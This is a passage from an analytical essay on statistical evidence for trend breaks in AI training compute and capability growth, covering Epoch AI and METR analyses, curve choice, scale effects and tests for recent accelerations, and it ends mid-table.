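The bootstrap intervals for this bend are very wide. The best estimate of its date is December 2018, but the interval runs from November 2013 to October 2023. The interval for growth after the bend runs from 3.9x to more than 100,000x a year, and the upper end is implausible. In some resamples, the search put the bend so late that the last segment covered only a few months. Epoch AI reasonably concluded that it had no robust evidence of a break but could not rule out an acceleration.

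### The slowdown among the largest models

The results were very different for frontier models, defined as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released. The analysts ran this comparison twice, with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

| | With both AlphaGo systems | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Bend: BIC compared with straight line | −37.9 | −20.9 |
| Bend: date | January 2018 | January 2018 |
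| Bend: later growth per year | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) |
| Bend and jump: BIC compared with straight line | −44.2 | −19.2 |
| Bend and jump: date | June 2018 | August 2018 |
| Bend and jump: later growth per year | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) |
| Hyperbolic: BIC compared with straight line | +36.7 | +39.1 |

(Epoch AI calls some of its intervals 90% in one place and 80% in another, so they are best taken as approximate.)

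Both kinds of break had a lower BIC than the straight line in every resample, and hyperbolic growth fitted far worse. The evidence for a bend also holds after correcting for searching. The p-values imply improvements of about 48 points with the AlphaGo systems and 31 without them, both above the 1% critical value of 12.59.

Serial correlation could weaken this result. If half of each error carried over to the next model, the improvements would shrink to about a third of their size, or roughly 16 and 10.5. The second would still be significant at 5%, but no longer at 1%.

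Cross-validation supports the bend more weakly. Adding the bend reduces the cross-validation error from 0.74 to 0.63 with the AlphaGo systems, but only from 0.53 to 0.51 without them. Cross-validation is also a poor guide to forecasting here, because when a randomly chosen model is left out, the models released just before and after it usually stay in. The test therefore mostly measures how well a curve fills gaps between known models.

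The best-fitting bend in 2018 is an acceleration among all notable models but a slowdown among the top ten. Epoch AI's growth rates fit this pattern. For notable models, the rate was 3.2x a year up to June 2020 and 4.1x over the whole period to May 2024. For frontier models, it was 6.9x up to June 2020 and 5.3x over the whole period. Someone who wanted to report either a speedup or a slowdown in compute growth around 2018 could find a defensible model set in the same database.

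Epoch AI suggests that a "compute overhang" may explain the slowdown, though its analysts say they are not confident in this explanation. On this account, experiments before 2018 were small compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, and growth became harder. The 2022 paper gave four other possible reasons for slow growth among its large-scale models: the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building big clusters, limited budgets, and models that companies never disclosed.

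### Leaving out the AlphaGo systems

If the fit allows only a bend, leaving out the two AlphaGo systems raises the later growth rate from 3.3x to 4.2x a year. Over five years, that raises total growth from 410-fold to 1,260-fold.

Epoch AI excluded the AlphaGo systems as untypical of modern machine learning, because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. That argument is reasonable, but it also applies to OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which Epoch AI didn't exclude. Both are 2019 systems that learned games by reinforcement learning, using large amounts of compute. The AlphaGo systems differed mainly in being so far off the trend line.

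Excluding the AlphaGo systems matters much less if the line can jump as well as bend. With them included, the curve with a bend and a jump has the lowest BIC and gives later growth of 4.4x a year. Without them, the curve with only a bend has the lowest BIC and gives 4.2x. So an analyst who used the curve with the lowest BIC would get nearly the same growth rate either way. In its text, Epoch AI describes the curve with only a bend as the best fit when the AlphaGo systems are included, which gives 3.3x a year. But according to its table and a footnote, the curve with a jump fits better.

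The later revision of the compute estimates may settle whether to exclude AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. At the revised figures, AlphaGo Zero would have ranked fifth on Epoch AI's list at release, and AlphaGo Master tenth. Both would then be ordinary frontier models, with little reason to exclude them. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the database documentation does not explain the revision, and Epoch AI has not republished the 2024 comparison with the new figures.

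Andrew Lohn, who had co-written the 2022 extrapolation of OpenAI's trend, reported a slowdown before Epoch AI did. In *Scaling AI* (2023), he used Epoch AI's data but kept only models with at least 10% of the previous record-holder's compute. A bent line fitted these models better than a straight one by 32 BIC points. Using AIC, he estimated a one-in-fifty-million chance that the straight line was better. That estimate compares only two curves and doesn't account for his choice of which models to include.

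Lohn's rule makes the result especially sensitive to the AlphaGo systems. If AlphaGo Zero used around 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, as OpenAI's figures imply, then every later model needed at least 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to qualify. By the estimates on Epoch AI's later list, no model reached that level until September 2019. AlphaGo Zero alone could therefore remove almost two years of data just after the apparent slowdown. Epoch AI made a similar criticism and still found the slowdown with its own rule, so Lohn was probably right that growth had slowed.

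Lohn's prediction of what would happen next was less accurate. He thought companies had become more reluctant to increase their spending, and noted that the gap between successive GPT models had doubled each time, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. But the compute used in the largest known training run still grew by about 4.2x a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025.

### What counts as a frontier model

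Epoch AI had also changed its definition of the frontier. Under the old rule, with the threshold of 0.76 standard deviations, training compute for the largest models grew 3.7x a year from 2010 to May 2024 (3.4x to 4.0x). Under the top-ten rule, it grew 5.3x a year (4.9x to 5.7x). The intervals don't overlap, even though the data and the period are the same, and five-year forecasts based on the two rates differ sixfold. Compute for notable models in general grew 4.1x a year, which is faster than for the largest models under the old rule but slower than under the new one.

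Much of this difference probably comes from the growing number of models. The old rule keeps roughly the same share of models each year, while the new rule keeps a fixed number and so becomes more selective as the field grows. Epoch AI's later list has five notable models from 2010 and 64 from 2023. If the ranking starts in 2010, the first ten models all qualify, however small they are. Later models have to outrank far more models, which makes the fitted line steeper.

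The top-ten rule is still reasonable, because people who ask about the frontier usually want to know about a few of the largest models, not the top fifth. Epoch AI said it changed rules because the new one is simpler, less sensitive to outliers, and closer to what its analysts intuitively consider a frontier model. But they chose both rules partly by intuition, and the choice between them affects the growth rate more than excluding AlphaGo does.

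Epoch AI tested its top-10 cutoff by trying every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20. The growth rate stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x a year. A line with a bend and a jump beat the straight line by 38 to 53 BIC points, and it won in every resample. This is good evidence that the cutoff doesn't matter much, but the sixteen results aren't independent, because each set contains all the smaller ones. Judging by the BIC scores, Epoch AI also appears to have included the AlphaGo systems throughout. It didn't report whether the slowdown still appears at every cutoff when they are excluded.

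### Language models and individual companies

Training compute for language models grew much faster than for the rest, at 9.5x a year (7.4x to 12.2x) from June 2017 to May 2024. Epoch AI started this series with the transformer paper, partly because it had data on only 21 earlier language models. For all the language models in the series, a straight line had the lowest BIC. For the ten largest at each date, a line with a bend in June 2020 had a BIC 15 points lower than a straight line. The interval for the date of the bend ran from April 2019 to December 2021. After the bend, compute grew 5.0x a year (3.1x to 7.3x), or 6.7x if the fitted line could also jump.

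According to Epoch AI, language models started out small and grew quickly until they caught up with the largest models of any kind, around the time of GPT-3. After that, they could grow only as fast as the frontier. This explanation is convincing, and it shows that a trend break can come from the mix of models in the data. The 2020 slowdown in language models doesn't mean that hardware or budgets began to grow more slowly that year.

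Trends for individual companies are harder to estimate. Training compute for the largest models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind grew by about 5x a year, and for Meta's by 7x. But for OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone, it grew by 10.9x a year, with an interval from 4.0x to 62.6x. For Google DeepMind, a line with a bend and a jump had a BIC 34 points lower than the straight line but a higher cross-validation error. Epoch AI kept the straight line, a cautious choice that also shows its analysts did not always follow a large BIC difference.

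### Forecasting with the fitted trends

Epoch AI summarised all these results as growth of 4x to 5x a year and checked the figure against the largest models of the time. Growth of 4x a year from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP would give 4 × 10^25 by December 2023, and 5x would give 8 × 10^25. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released that month, used an estimated 5 × 10^25.

The growth rates came from data that included the models they were meant to predict, so this was not a real forecast. Epoch AI also calculated the rates an analyst could have used in June 2020, which were 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for frontier models. Depending on which rate the analyst chose, the prediction for the largest model of December 2023 would have been between about 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The true value lies inside that range, but the top of the range is fifteen times the bottom.

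Grok 4 offers a test on data from after the reanalysis. Extending the trends from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to July 2025 gives these predictions:

| Growth rate used | Predicted compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 3.3x (bend, with AlphaGo) | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| 4.2x (bend, without AlphaGo) | 4.8 × 10^26 |
| 5.3x (no break) | 7.1 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4, estimated | 5 × 10^26 |

The 4.2x trend comes closest, but this is weak support for it. The three predictions differ by only a factor of two, and the estimates for both models could easily be off by that much.

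### Which boundaries Epoch AI still uses

The boundary around 2010 is by far the best supported, although nobody has shown that it was a sharp bend. The slowdown around 2018 is well supported for the largest models, but its size depends on the analysis, and it doesn't appear among notable models in general. The large-scale era starting in 2015 has the weakest support, because it relied on a group of models chosen by eye and the jump that seemed to mark its start has largely disappeared from the newer data.

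Epoch AI seems to have dropped the three eras. In 2022, it already used only two growth rates to project training compute to 2080, one from before 2010 and one from after, and assumed that growth would eventually return to the slower rate. The web page summarising the original paper now directs readers to the 2024 analysis. Epoch AI's current dashboard gives one growth rate for frontier language models since 2020, calculated from the top five models, and does not mention eras.

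Epoch AI still uses the term "large-scale", but now applies it to any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a fixed threshold that also appears in some AI regulations. AlphaGo Fan, which once marked the start of the Large-Scale Era, falls below that threshold.

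## How the choice of metric, scale and curve affects the 2024 acceleration

Training compute is a count of arithmetic operations, and an operation in 2012 counts the same as one in 2024, so people who disagree about compute trends at least agree on the unit. AI capability has no such unit, so an analyst testing whether capabilities improved faster in 2024 also has to choose what to measure and how to space the scale.

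### METR's doubling times

Rein told Filan that Ben West, who co-led METR's time-horizon project, drew the first version of the graph in December 2024, probably using only that year's models. It showed time horizons doubling every four months. The team then added older models to see whether the trend extended backwards, and the longer series gave METR's well-known doubling time of seven months. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do almost nothing that takes a person a minute or more, so METR had to write 66 very short tasks to measure them.

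Kwa and colleagues report several estimates for different models and tasks.

| Models | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | All | 207 days |
| 2023 to 2025 | Without the short tasks | 172 days |
| 2024 only | All | 143 days |
| 2024 only | Without the short tasks | About three months |

They considered the difference between 207 and 172 days within the margin of error. They also said the faster trend from 2024 on might be noise, because it rested on seven frontier models, and recommended that later work test for a change in slope.

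In January 2026 METR switched to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, which changed the measurements. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, the overall trend stayed similar, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The time horizon of the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes.

Shortening the doubling time from 165 to 131 days makes the slope 26% steeper. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the steeper slope implies almost three times as much growth. The revised estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was only 11% higher, so most of the steepening must have come from changes to other models' estimates. METR adjusted its figures again in March 2026, after finding a mistake in the regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming too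 extreme.

### The first model in the fit

The doubling time also depends on where the series starts. The data file published with Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, includes time horizons from METR's original task set. Fifteen of the models set a record. The table shows the doubling times found by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of these fifteen models' time horizons. Each fit starts with a different model and ends with Claude Opus 4.5.

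| First model | Release date in the file | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | November 2019 | 188 days |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 192 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 172 days |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 152 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 140 days |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 136 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 150 days |

Over two years, a doubling time of 192 days multiplies the time horizon by 14, and one of 136 days multiplies it by 41. The estimated doubling time falls as the start date of the fit moves towards mid-2024 and then levels off, as it would if the trend had steepened in 2024. But the seven fits share most of their data, so their agreement is weak evidence that it did.

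Epoch AI fitted a bend to METR's series and put it in October 2024, with a 40% acceleration. Refitting the 15 records gives nearly the same result, with the doubling time falling from 199 days to 139, a 44% increase in slope. The F statistic is about 10.3, which exceeds the critical values for a searched break date at both the 10% level (7.58) and the 5% level (9.11).

Small changes to the data can make this evidence much stronger or weaker. The bend stays in mid-October 2024 throughout the next table.

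| Models | Increase in slope | F |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 records | 44% | 10.3 |
| Without Claude Opus 4.5 | 34% | 5.7 |
| With GPT-3.5 added | 44% | 7.5 |
| From GPT-4 on | 75% | 15 |
| From GPT-4 on, without Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 11 |

GPT-3.5 is missing from the 15 records because the file dates it to September 2023, when GPT-4 was already ahead. That is the release date of a later version of GPT-3.5, the only one METR could test. Kwa and colleagues instead use the original release date, March 2022, which makes GPT-3.5 a record. Either using this date or leaving out the newest model makes the break insignificant even at the 10% level. Starting the series with GPT-4 makes the break much stronger, because time horizons grew slowly from early 2023 to mid-2024.

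All five versions show an acceleration, but its size ranges from 34% to 75%. Rein told Filan in September 2025 that fitting piecewise lines to 10 or 15 points is "pretty sketchy". He guessed, with low confidence, that time horizons were now doubling every four months, a rate that had predicted new models much better than a seven-month doubling time.

### Epoch AI's April 2026 study

Epoch AI tried to reduce this dependence on single choices by testing many combinations. The April 2026 study used four metrics:

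- ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, from the revised task set
- a mathematics index, built from individual questions in several benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems

The analysts prepared each metric's data in four ways. One kept only models that set a record on release. Another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two turned the records into daily series, either by carrying the best score forward until a model beat it or by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. The straight-line series addresses the problem that progress can look faster when companies release models more often, even if it hasn't sped up.

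They then fitted eight curves to each series, with t as the time in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Can jump and change |
| Piecewise line | Straight, or with one bend if BIC favours it | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but by less and less |
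| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Because the analysts had already taken the logarithm of the time horizons, a straight line means exponential growth in task length, and the exponential curve means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

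Four metrics, four ways of preparing the data and eight curves make 128 fits. To compare the curves, Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates forecasting. For ECI, the first training window ended in June 2024. The analysts fitted each curve to the data up to then, measured how far its predictions missed the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated this. They calculated errors for the next point and for periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, but chose six months as the main measure beforehand so that they could not pick the period with the most striking result. Expanding windows also avoid a weakness of Epoch AI's earlier compute study, which held out random tenths of the data for testing, so most test points had neighbours in the training data.

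ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of faster progress than a single straight line from 2023 onward would imply. Across the three, fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Epoch AI reports that its main conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

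WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line fit it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in slope could easily go undetected.

On each of the three accelerating metrics, several smooth curves predicted nearly as well as the reasoning split, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. It used a lenient rule for near-ties, counting a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of trials. Each trial left out one observation, or a tenth of the data for a daily series. In a series of fewer than 20 models, one trial is more than 5% of the total, so a curve qualified if it beat the winner in just one trial.

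The reasoning split also had the advantage of hindsight, which cross-validation could not remove. The analysts added this curve knowing that reasoning models had arrived and had done well. In June 2024 nobody could have fitted a line to such models, because none had been released. The curve's accuracy shows that the split is useful for forecasting once a new kind of model is known, but not that anyone could have predicted the acceleration.

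### A bend, a jump or a smooth curve

The shape of the acceleration matters more for forecasts than for describing the past. A jump brings every later date forward by the same amount, while a steeper slope brings distant dates forward more than near ones. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, whose time horizon was 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1. Halving every time horizon would delay that by only 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. With a smooth curve, the pace keeps rising, so the forecasts diverge more every year.

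More recent ECI data show how large these differences are. Epoch AI updated its analysis with scores from September 2026 and found that the reasoning frontier had advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Across both groups, 18 models set an overall record, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The table compares four ordinary least-squares fits to those records. Its "typical miss" is the root-mean-square distance between the records and the curve.

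| Curve | Typical miss (points) | Pace in June 2026 (points a year) | Forecast for June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.0 | 13.6 | 175 |
| Quadratic | 2.2 | 20.9 | 188 |
| Bend only | 1.3 | 15.8 | 179 |
| Jump and bend, with the first reasoning models | 1.0 | 14.2 | 176 |

The last two curves differ by less than three points after a year, or about two months of progress. The quadratic forecast is almost 12 points above the forecast from the curve with a jump and a bend, which is ten months of progress at the recent pace. The quadratic fits badly because the record has risen in a nearly straight line since late 2024. A smooth curve can still do well in Epoch AI's cross-validation, which tests predictions for the next six months rather than the fit to the whole history.

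A jump with no change in slope does not plausibly explain the ECI data. Epoch AI's two lines are 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. If progress had then continued at the non-reasoning pace, the frontier would have reached about 148 by June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

Kwa and colleagues at METR fitted an exponential curve to time horizons because it explained at least 96% of the variation with two parameters, and they thought anything more flexible would probably overfit 12 frontier models. A double exponential with little curvature and the early part of an S-shaped curve both look almost the same as an exponential. METR notes that before growth starts to slow, tiny changes in the data can produce very different ceilings for an S-shaped curve. A good exponential fit therefore doesn't rule out a later speed-up or plateau.

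### How the scale changes the trend

Whether a trend looks straight depends on how the scale is spaced. Suppose x rises in a straight line and an analyst plots y = f(x). The slope of y is f′(x) times the slope of x, so it changes over time unless f is linear. Taking logarithms makes a steady rise appear to slow down, and exponentiating makes it appear to speed up.

METR's data can be plotted on three reasonable scales. This table uses the original task set and a straight line between the start and end points of each period.

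| Period | Average score (percentage points a year) | Time horizon (doublings a year) | Time horizon (minutes gained a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 9 | 1.4 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 2.8 | 189 |

After June 2024, the pace of progress roughly doubled when measured in average score or in doublings, but rose eighteenfold when measured in minutes. The scale also affects the direction of the earlier change, after GPT-4. For the same models and tasks, progress sped up by about 30% in average score but slowed by almost a quarter in doublings.

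A smooth change of scale can create or remove a gradual curve in the trend, but not a sharp bend. If the true trend has a sharp bend, the ratio of the slope just after it to the slope just before it is the same on every smooth scale, because rescaling by a function f multiplies both slopes by f′(x), where x is the metric's value at the bend. But with 15 or 20 noisy points, nobody can reliably tell a sharp bend from a gradual curve.

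The spacing between models on ECI comes from the logistic curve, an S-shaped formula that converts benchmark scores into capability. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of capability, and so does going from 73% to 88%. These gains count as equal because of the choice of curve, not because anyone has measured that they take equal ability. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models somewhat differently. Epoch AI's finding that ECI rose 85% faster after April 2024 therefore applies to capability as measured on the logistic scale.

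Errors in difficulty ratings can also make a trend steeper. Kwa and colleagues recalculated time horizons for six models using tasks from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with task times estimated by its annotators. The doubling time was about 70 days, half the 143 days on METR's own tasks.

| Model | Time horizon on METR's tasks | Time horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
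| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the time horizon grew sixfold on METR's tasks and about sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified. METR paid programmers to attempt four SWE-bench Verified tasks that annotators had estimated would take under 15 minutes, and the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If the easy tasks take longer than their labels indicate, the weaker models, which mostly solve easy tasks, get time horizons that are too short, which makes later progress look too fast.

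### Whether ECI and time horizons share an artefact

People often cite the acceleration in time horizons as confirmation of the one in ECI. But the two metrics are built in similar ways. METR's formula for the probability that a model completes a task is

p = σ(β·(log h − log t))

where σ is the logistic curve, h is the model's time horizon, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ECI formula with log h as capability and log t as difficulty. METR gets the difficulty from human working times, while Epoch AI estimates it from the scores, but both analyses combine tests from different periods and assume that success follows the same kind of curve on all of them.

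A sceptic can argue that in both cases the tests changed at about the same time as the models. As old benchmarks became too easy, researchers wrote harder ones, many of them about mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Suppose that knowledge improves by 8 points every year and reasoning by 16. An index that weights knowledge at 80% and reasoning at 20% rises by 9.6 points a year. If new benchmarks change the weights to 40% and 60%, the index rises by 12.8 points a year, a third faster, though neither ability has sped up.

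Long tasks could produce a similar effect in METR's data. When a model has to get every step of a task right, small gains in reliability compound. Improving from 95% to 98% per step raises success on a one-step task by only three percentage points, but on a 50-step task it raises success from 8% to 36%. METR's series uses one-step tasks for its oldest models and much longer tasks for the newer ones, and Kwa and colleagues found a drop in success rates where the two sets meet. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady improvement could look like an acceleration as models move from one set to the other.

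The dates fit poorly with this explanation for METR's series. GPT-3.5 completed 95% of the short tasks and 1% of the main set of longer ones, while GPT-4 completed 98% of the short tasks and 23% of the longer ones. Progress therefore began to depend on the longer tasks around March 2023, a year and a half before the estimated bend. Almost all the differences among models from GPT-4 on come from the longer tasks, and the evidence for a bend in October 2024 is stronger for those models than for the whole series (F of 15 instead of 10.3). The join between the two task sets can't explain a bend among those later models, although differences among the longer tasks might.

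The objection is harder to answer for ECI. The best reply is that the acceleration also appears in Epoch AI's mathematics index, which the analysts built separately, using individual questions. That index covers only mathematics, so a shift from general knowledge to mathematics can't explain the result. But most of its benchmarks date from 2024 or later, so the mix of questions could still favour newer models. The index also uses the same kind of logistic model. It covers many of the same AI models too, so an unusually good year of releases would affect all three metrics.

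WeirdML's lack of acceleration doesn't settle the question either. A single benchmark with a fixed set of problems should show no acceleration if the other metrics sped up only because their tests changed, but also if companies trained their models mainly for other kinds of work, as Epoch AI suggests. Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating metrics concentrate on work that computers can check automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, and that other abilities may not have sped up as much. Better evidence would come from a fixed set of tasks, outside mathematics and programming, that are neither impossible nor trivial for the models of 2022 or 2026.

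### Reasoning models and the date of the break

The dates of the acceleration don't neatly match its most common explanation, the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's best-fitting bend in ECI is in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and its 90% interval ends before that release. The October 2024 bend in time horizons fits the explanation better, since it came a month after o1-preview. But the model that set the record that month was an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model. Its time horizon was 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview.

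The type of curve accounts for part of the mismatch. If the data contain both a jump and a bend, a fit that allows only a bend tends to put the bend near where the two true lines would cross. In Epoch AI's update, the reasoning line is 4.7 points higher on the day o1-preview came out and 7.8 points a year steeper. Extended backwards, it meets the non-reasoning line 4.7/7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in early February 2024. A jump in September could therefore produce an estimated bend in the spring. The interval doesn't account for this error, because every resample uses the same kind of curve.

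But the non-reasoning models also sped up before September 2024. According to the same update, the best score rose by only 0.3 points in the year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the following year, non-reasoning models gained 11 points, reaching 137.6 with GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's comparison of 14 and 6 points a year is very sensitive to GPT-4, the first model in the non-reasoning series. GPT-4 came almost a year before the next model in the series, so it has a large influence on the slope.

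| Non-reasoning series | Slope (points a year) | Reasoning slope relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| All ten models, from GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.2 times |
| Without GPT-4 | 10.8 | 1.3 times |

Epoch AI started with GPT-4 because it considered the model the first genuine frontier model in the standard ECI data. That rule is sensible, and leaving GPT-4 out would discard the only evidence about the slow year of 2023. But the result without GPT-4 shows that the doubling of pace partly reflects the contrast between 2023 and the period after it. The jump is more stable, with a gap between the two lines in September 2024 of 4.9 points without GPT-4 and 4.7 with it.

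The result also depends on how Epoch AI sorts the models. For simplicity, it counts every model released after GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as a reasoning model. After that, the label depends only on release date, so the analysis can't show how the non-reasoning trend would have continued. One later example suggests that non-reasoning models kept improving quickly. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the original Kimi K2 in July 2025, four months before a separate "Thinking" version. The original scored 140.6, while the 10.8-point line predicts 141.3 for that date and the 6.4-point line predicts 137.9.

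These dates count against the idea that the acceleration came only from models reasoning at length before they answer. They fit better with a broader change in how companies trained and ran their models. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, developers began to use more reinforcement learning after the initial training, use more computation on each answer, and have models write out their reasoning. Some of these changes could have improved models released before o1-preview and non-reasoning models released after it. Trend data can't separate their effects, because the changes came almost together and companies seldom disclose how much of each they used.

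## Testing for a break in the most recent data

The most recent breaks matter most for forecasts and are the hardest to establish. When Epoch AI dated the capability acceleration to April 2024, it had 20 months of later releases to work with. The accelerations claimed in 2026 were about a year old at most, and one rested on a single model.

### What a few models can show

If there is only one model after the break date, a trend line that can bend at that date can always pass exactly through that model's data point. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objected to piecewise fits for this reason. The problem shrinks as more models are added after the break, but more slowly if the line can also jump there.

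Suppose a capability index rises by 15 points a year, a new record is set every two months, and records typically differ from the trend by 1.3 points, as they did in the ECI data up to June 2026. The table gives the 95% margin of error for the change in slope if the trend line before the break and the break date are known exactly.

| Models after the break | Line can only bend (points a year) | Line can bend and jump (points a year) |
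|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±15 | no estimate possible |
| 2 | ±6.8 | ±22 |
| 3 | ±4.1 | ±11 |
| 5 | ±2.1 | ±4.8 |
| 10 | ±0.8 | ±1.7 |

Doubling the pace would add 15 points a year. Detecting that would take two models if the trend line can only bend, and three if it can also jump. Detecting a 30% speed-up, or 4.5 extra points a year, would take three models if the line can only bend and six, or a year of releases, if it can also jump. Real margins of error are wider because analysts also have to estimate the old line and usually search for the date of the break.

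The last model's score strongly affects these estimates. With three models after the break, an error of two points in that score changes the estimated slope by 2.6 points a year if the line can only bend, and by 6 if it can jump. The sup-F test skips the ends of a series, so with 18 records it can't find a break among the last two or three models, which are the ones people are asking about.

Some breaks that rest on very few data points turn out to be real. The post *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's first evidence of a speed-up in 2024 came from six data points, and that data from later models confirmed it. But Lyzhov's 2021 claim that compute growth had stalled also rested on a few newly added models, and growth soon resumed.

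### End-of-sample tests and repeated testing

Donald Andrews's *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (2003) describes a test for a break near the end of a series. The analyst measures how far the newest m points lie from the trend, then does the same for every earlier run of m consecutive points. If the newest run is farther from the trend than 95% of the earlier ones, the test rejects an unchanged trend at the 5% level. The test works even when m is very small. It doesn't assume normally distributed errors, and it allows for serial correlation because the earlier runs contain whatever correlation the series has. The analyst has to choose the break date in advance.

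AI record series are short for this test. If nothing has changed, the newest run of three consecutive models has roughly a 1 in 20 chance of being the most extreme of 20 such runs. Testing the last three models at the 5% level therefore requires at least 19 earlier runs, which means 21 earlier models. The 18 ECI records up to June 2026 contain only 13 earlier runs, and some of those come from before the 2024 acceleration.

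Another problem is that analysts test again whenever a new model comes out. Suppose an analyst knows the old trend, fixes a date, and after each later release tests whether the models since that date lie above or below the trend on average. Two such tests at the 5% level give a false alarm 8.3% of the time, slightly less often than two independent tests would, because the second reuses the first model's error. In 1969 the statistician Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated how this rate grows:

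| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

An analyst who plans ten tests can keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.011 each time. If the number of tests is unknown, the analyst can use sequential monitoring instead. Chu, Stinchcombe and White, in *Monitoring Structural Change* (1996), fit a trend to a past period and then add up the forecast errors as new data arrive. They raise an alarm only if the sum crosses a boundary that widens over time, which they set so that the chance of ever crossing it by accident is 5%. This makes detection slower, especially for changes that come long after monitoring begins.

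### The Rosetta Stone experiments

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly an index like ECI could reveal an acceleration. They simulated models whose capabilities rose in a straight line and then suddenly sped up, along with benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily. They generated benchmark scores from these and estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone. They then fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models, placing the bend at the date that fitted best, and reported an acceleration if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set ratio.

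With moderate noise, the program detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models accelerated. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, even between a doubling and an eightfold increase.

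The program also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. The rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. A likely reason is that the program compared the ratio of slopes with a fixed threshold, regardless of how few points it used to estimate the later slope.

With a false-alarm rate of 38%, a detection is weak evidence of a real acceleration. Even if the program never missed one, a detection would multiply the odds of an acceleration by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a probability of 20% to about 40%. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc, recommend using it only to flag cases for further investigation, and suggest borrowing better methods from sequential testing.

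The program can fit only one bend, which is a problem in 2026 because the data already contain the 2024 acceleration. When the program was run on the real scores available in 2025, it placed the bend in April 2024 and estimated a speed-up of 1.95 times, just below the threshold of two. One unusually good AI model in 2026 could push that ratio past two while the bend stayed in 2024. The program would then report an acceleration, but the result wouldn't be evidence of a recent change. Testing for a second acceleration requires a statistical model with at least two bends, or one fitted only to data from after the first bend.

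### Claude Mythos Preview

Four sets of evidence dominated the debate in 2026.

| Evidence | Series | Models after the break | Break date | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring | Anthropic's version of ECI | 1 | The new model itself | About 3x |
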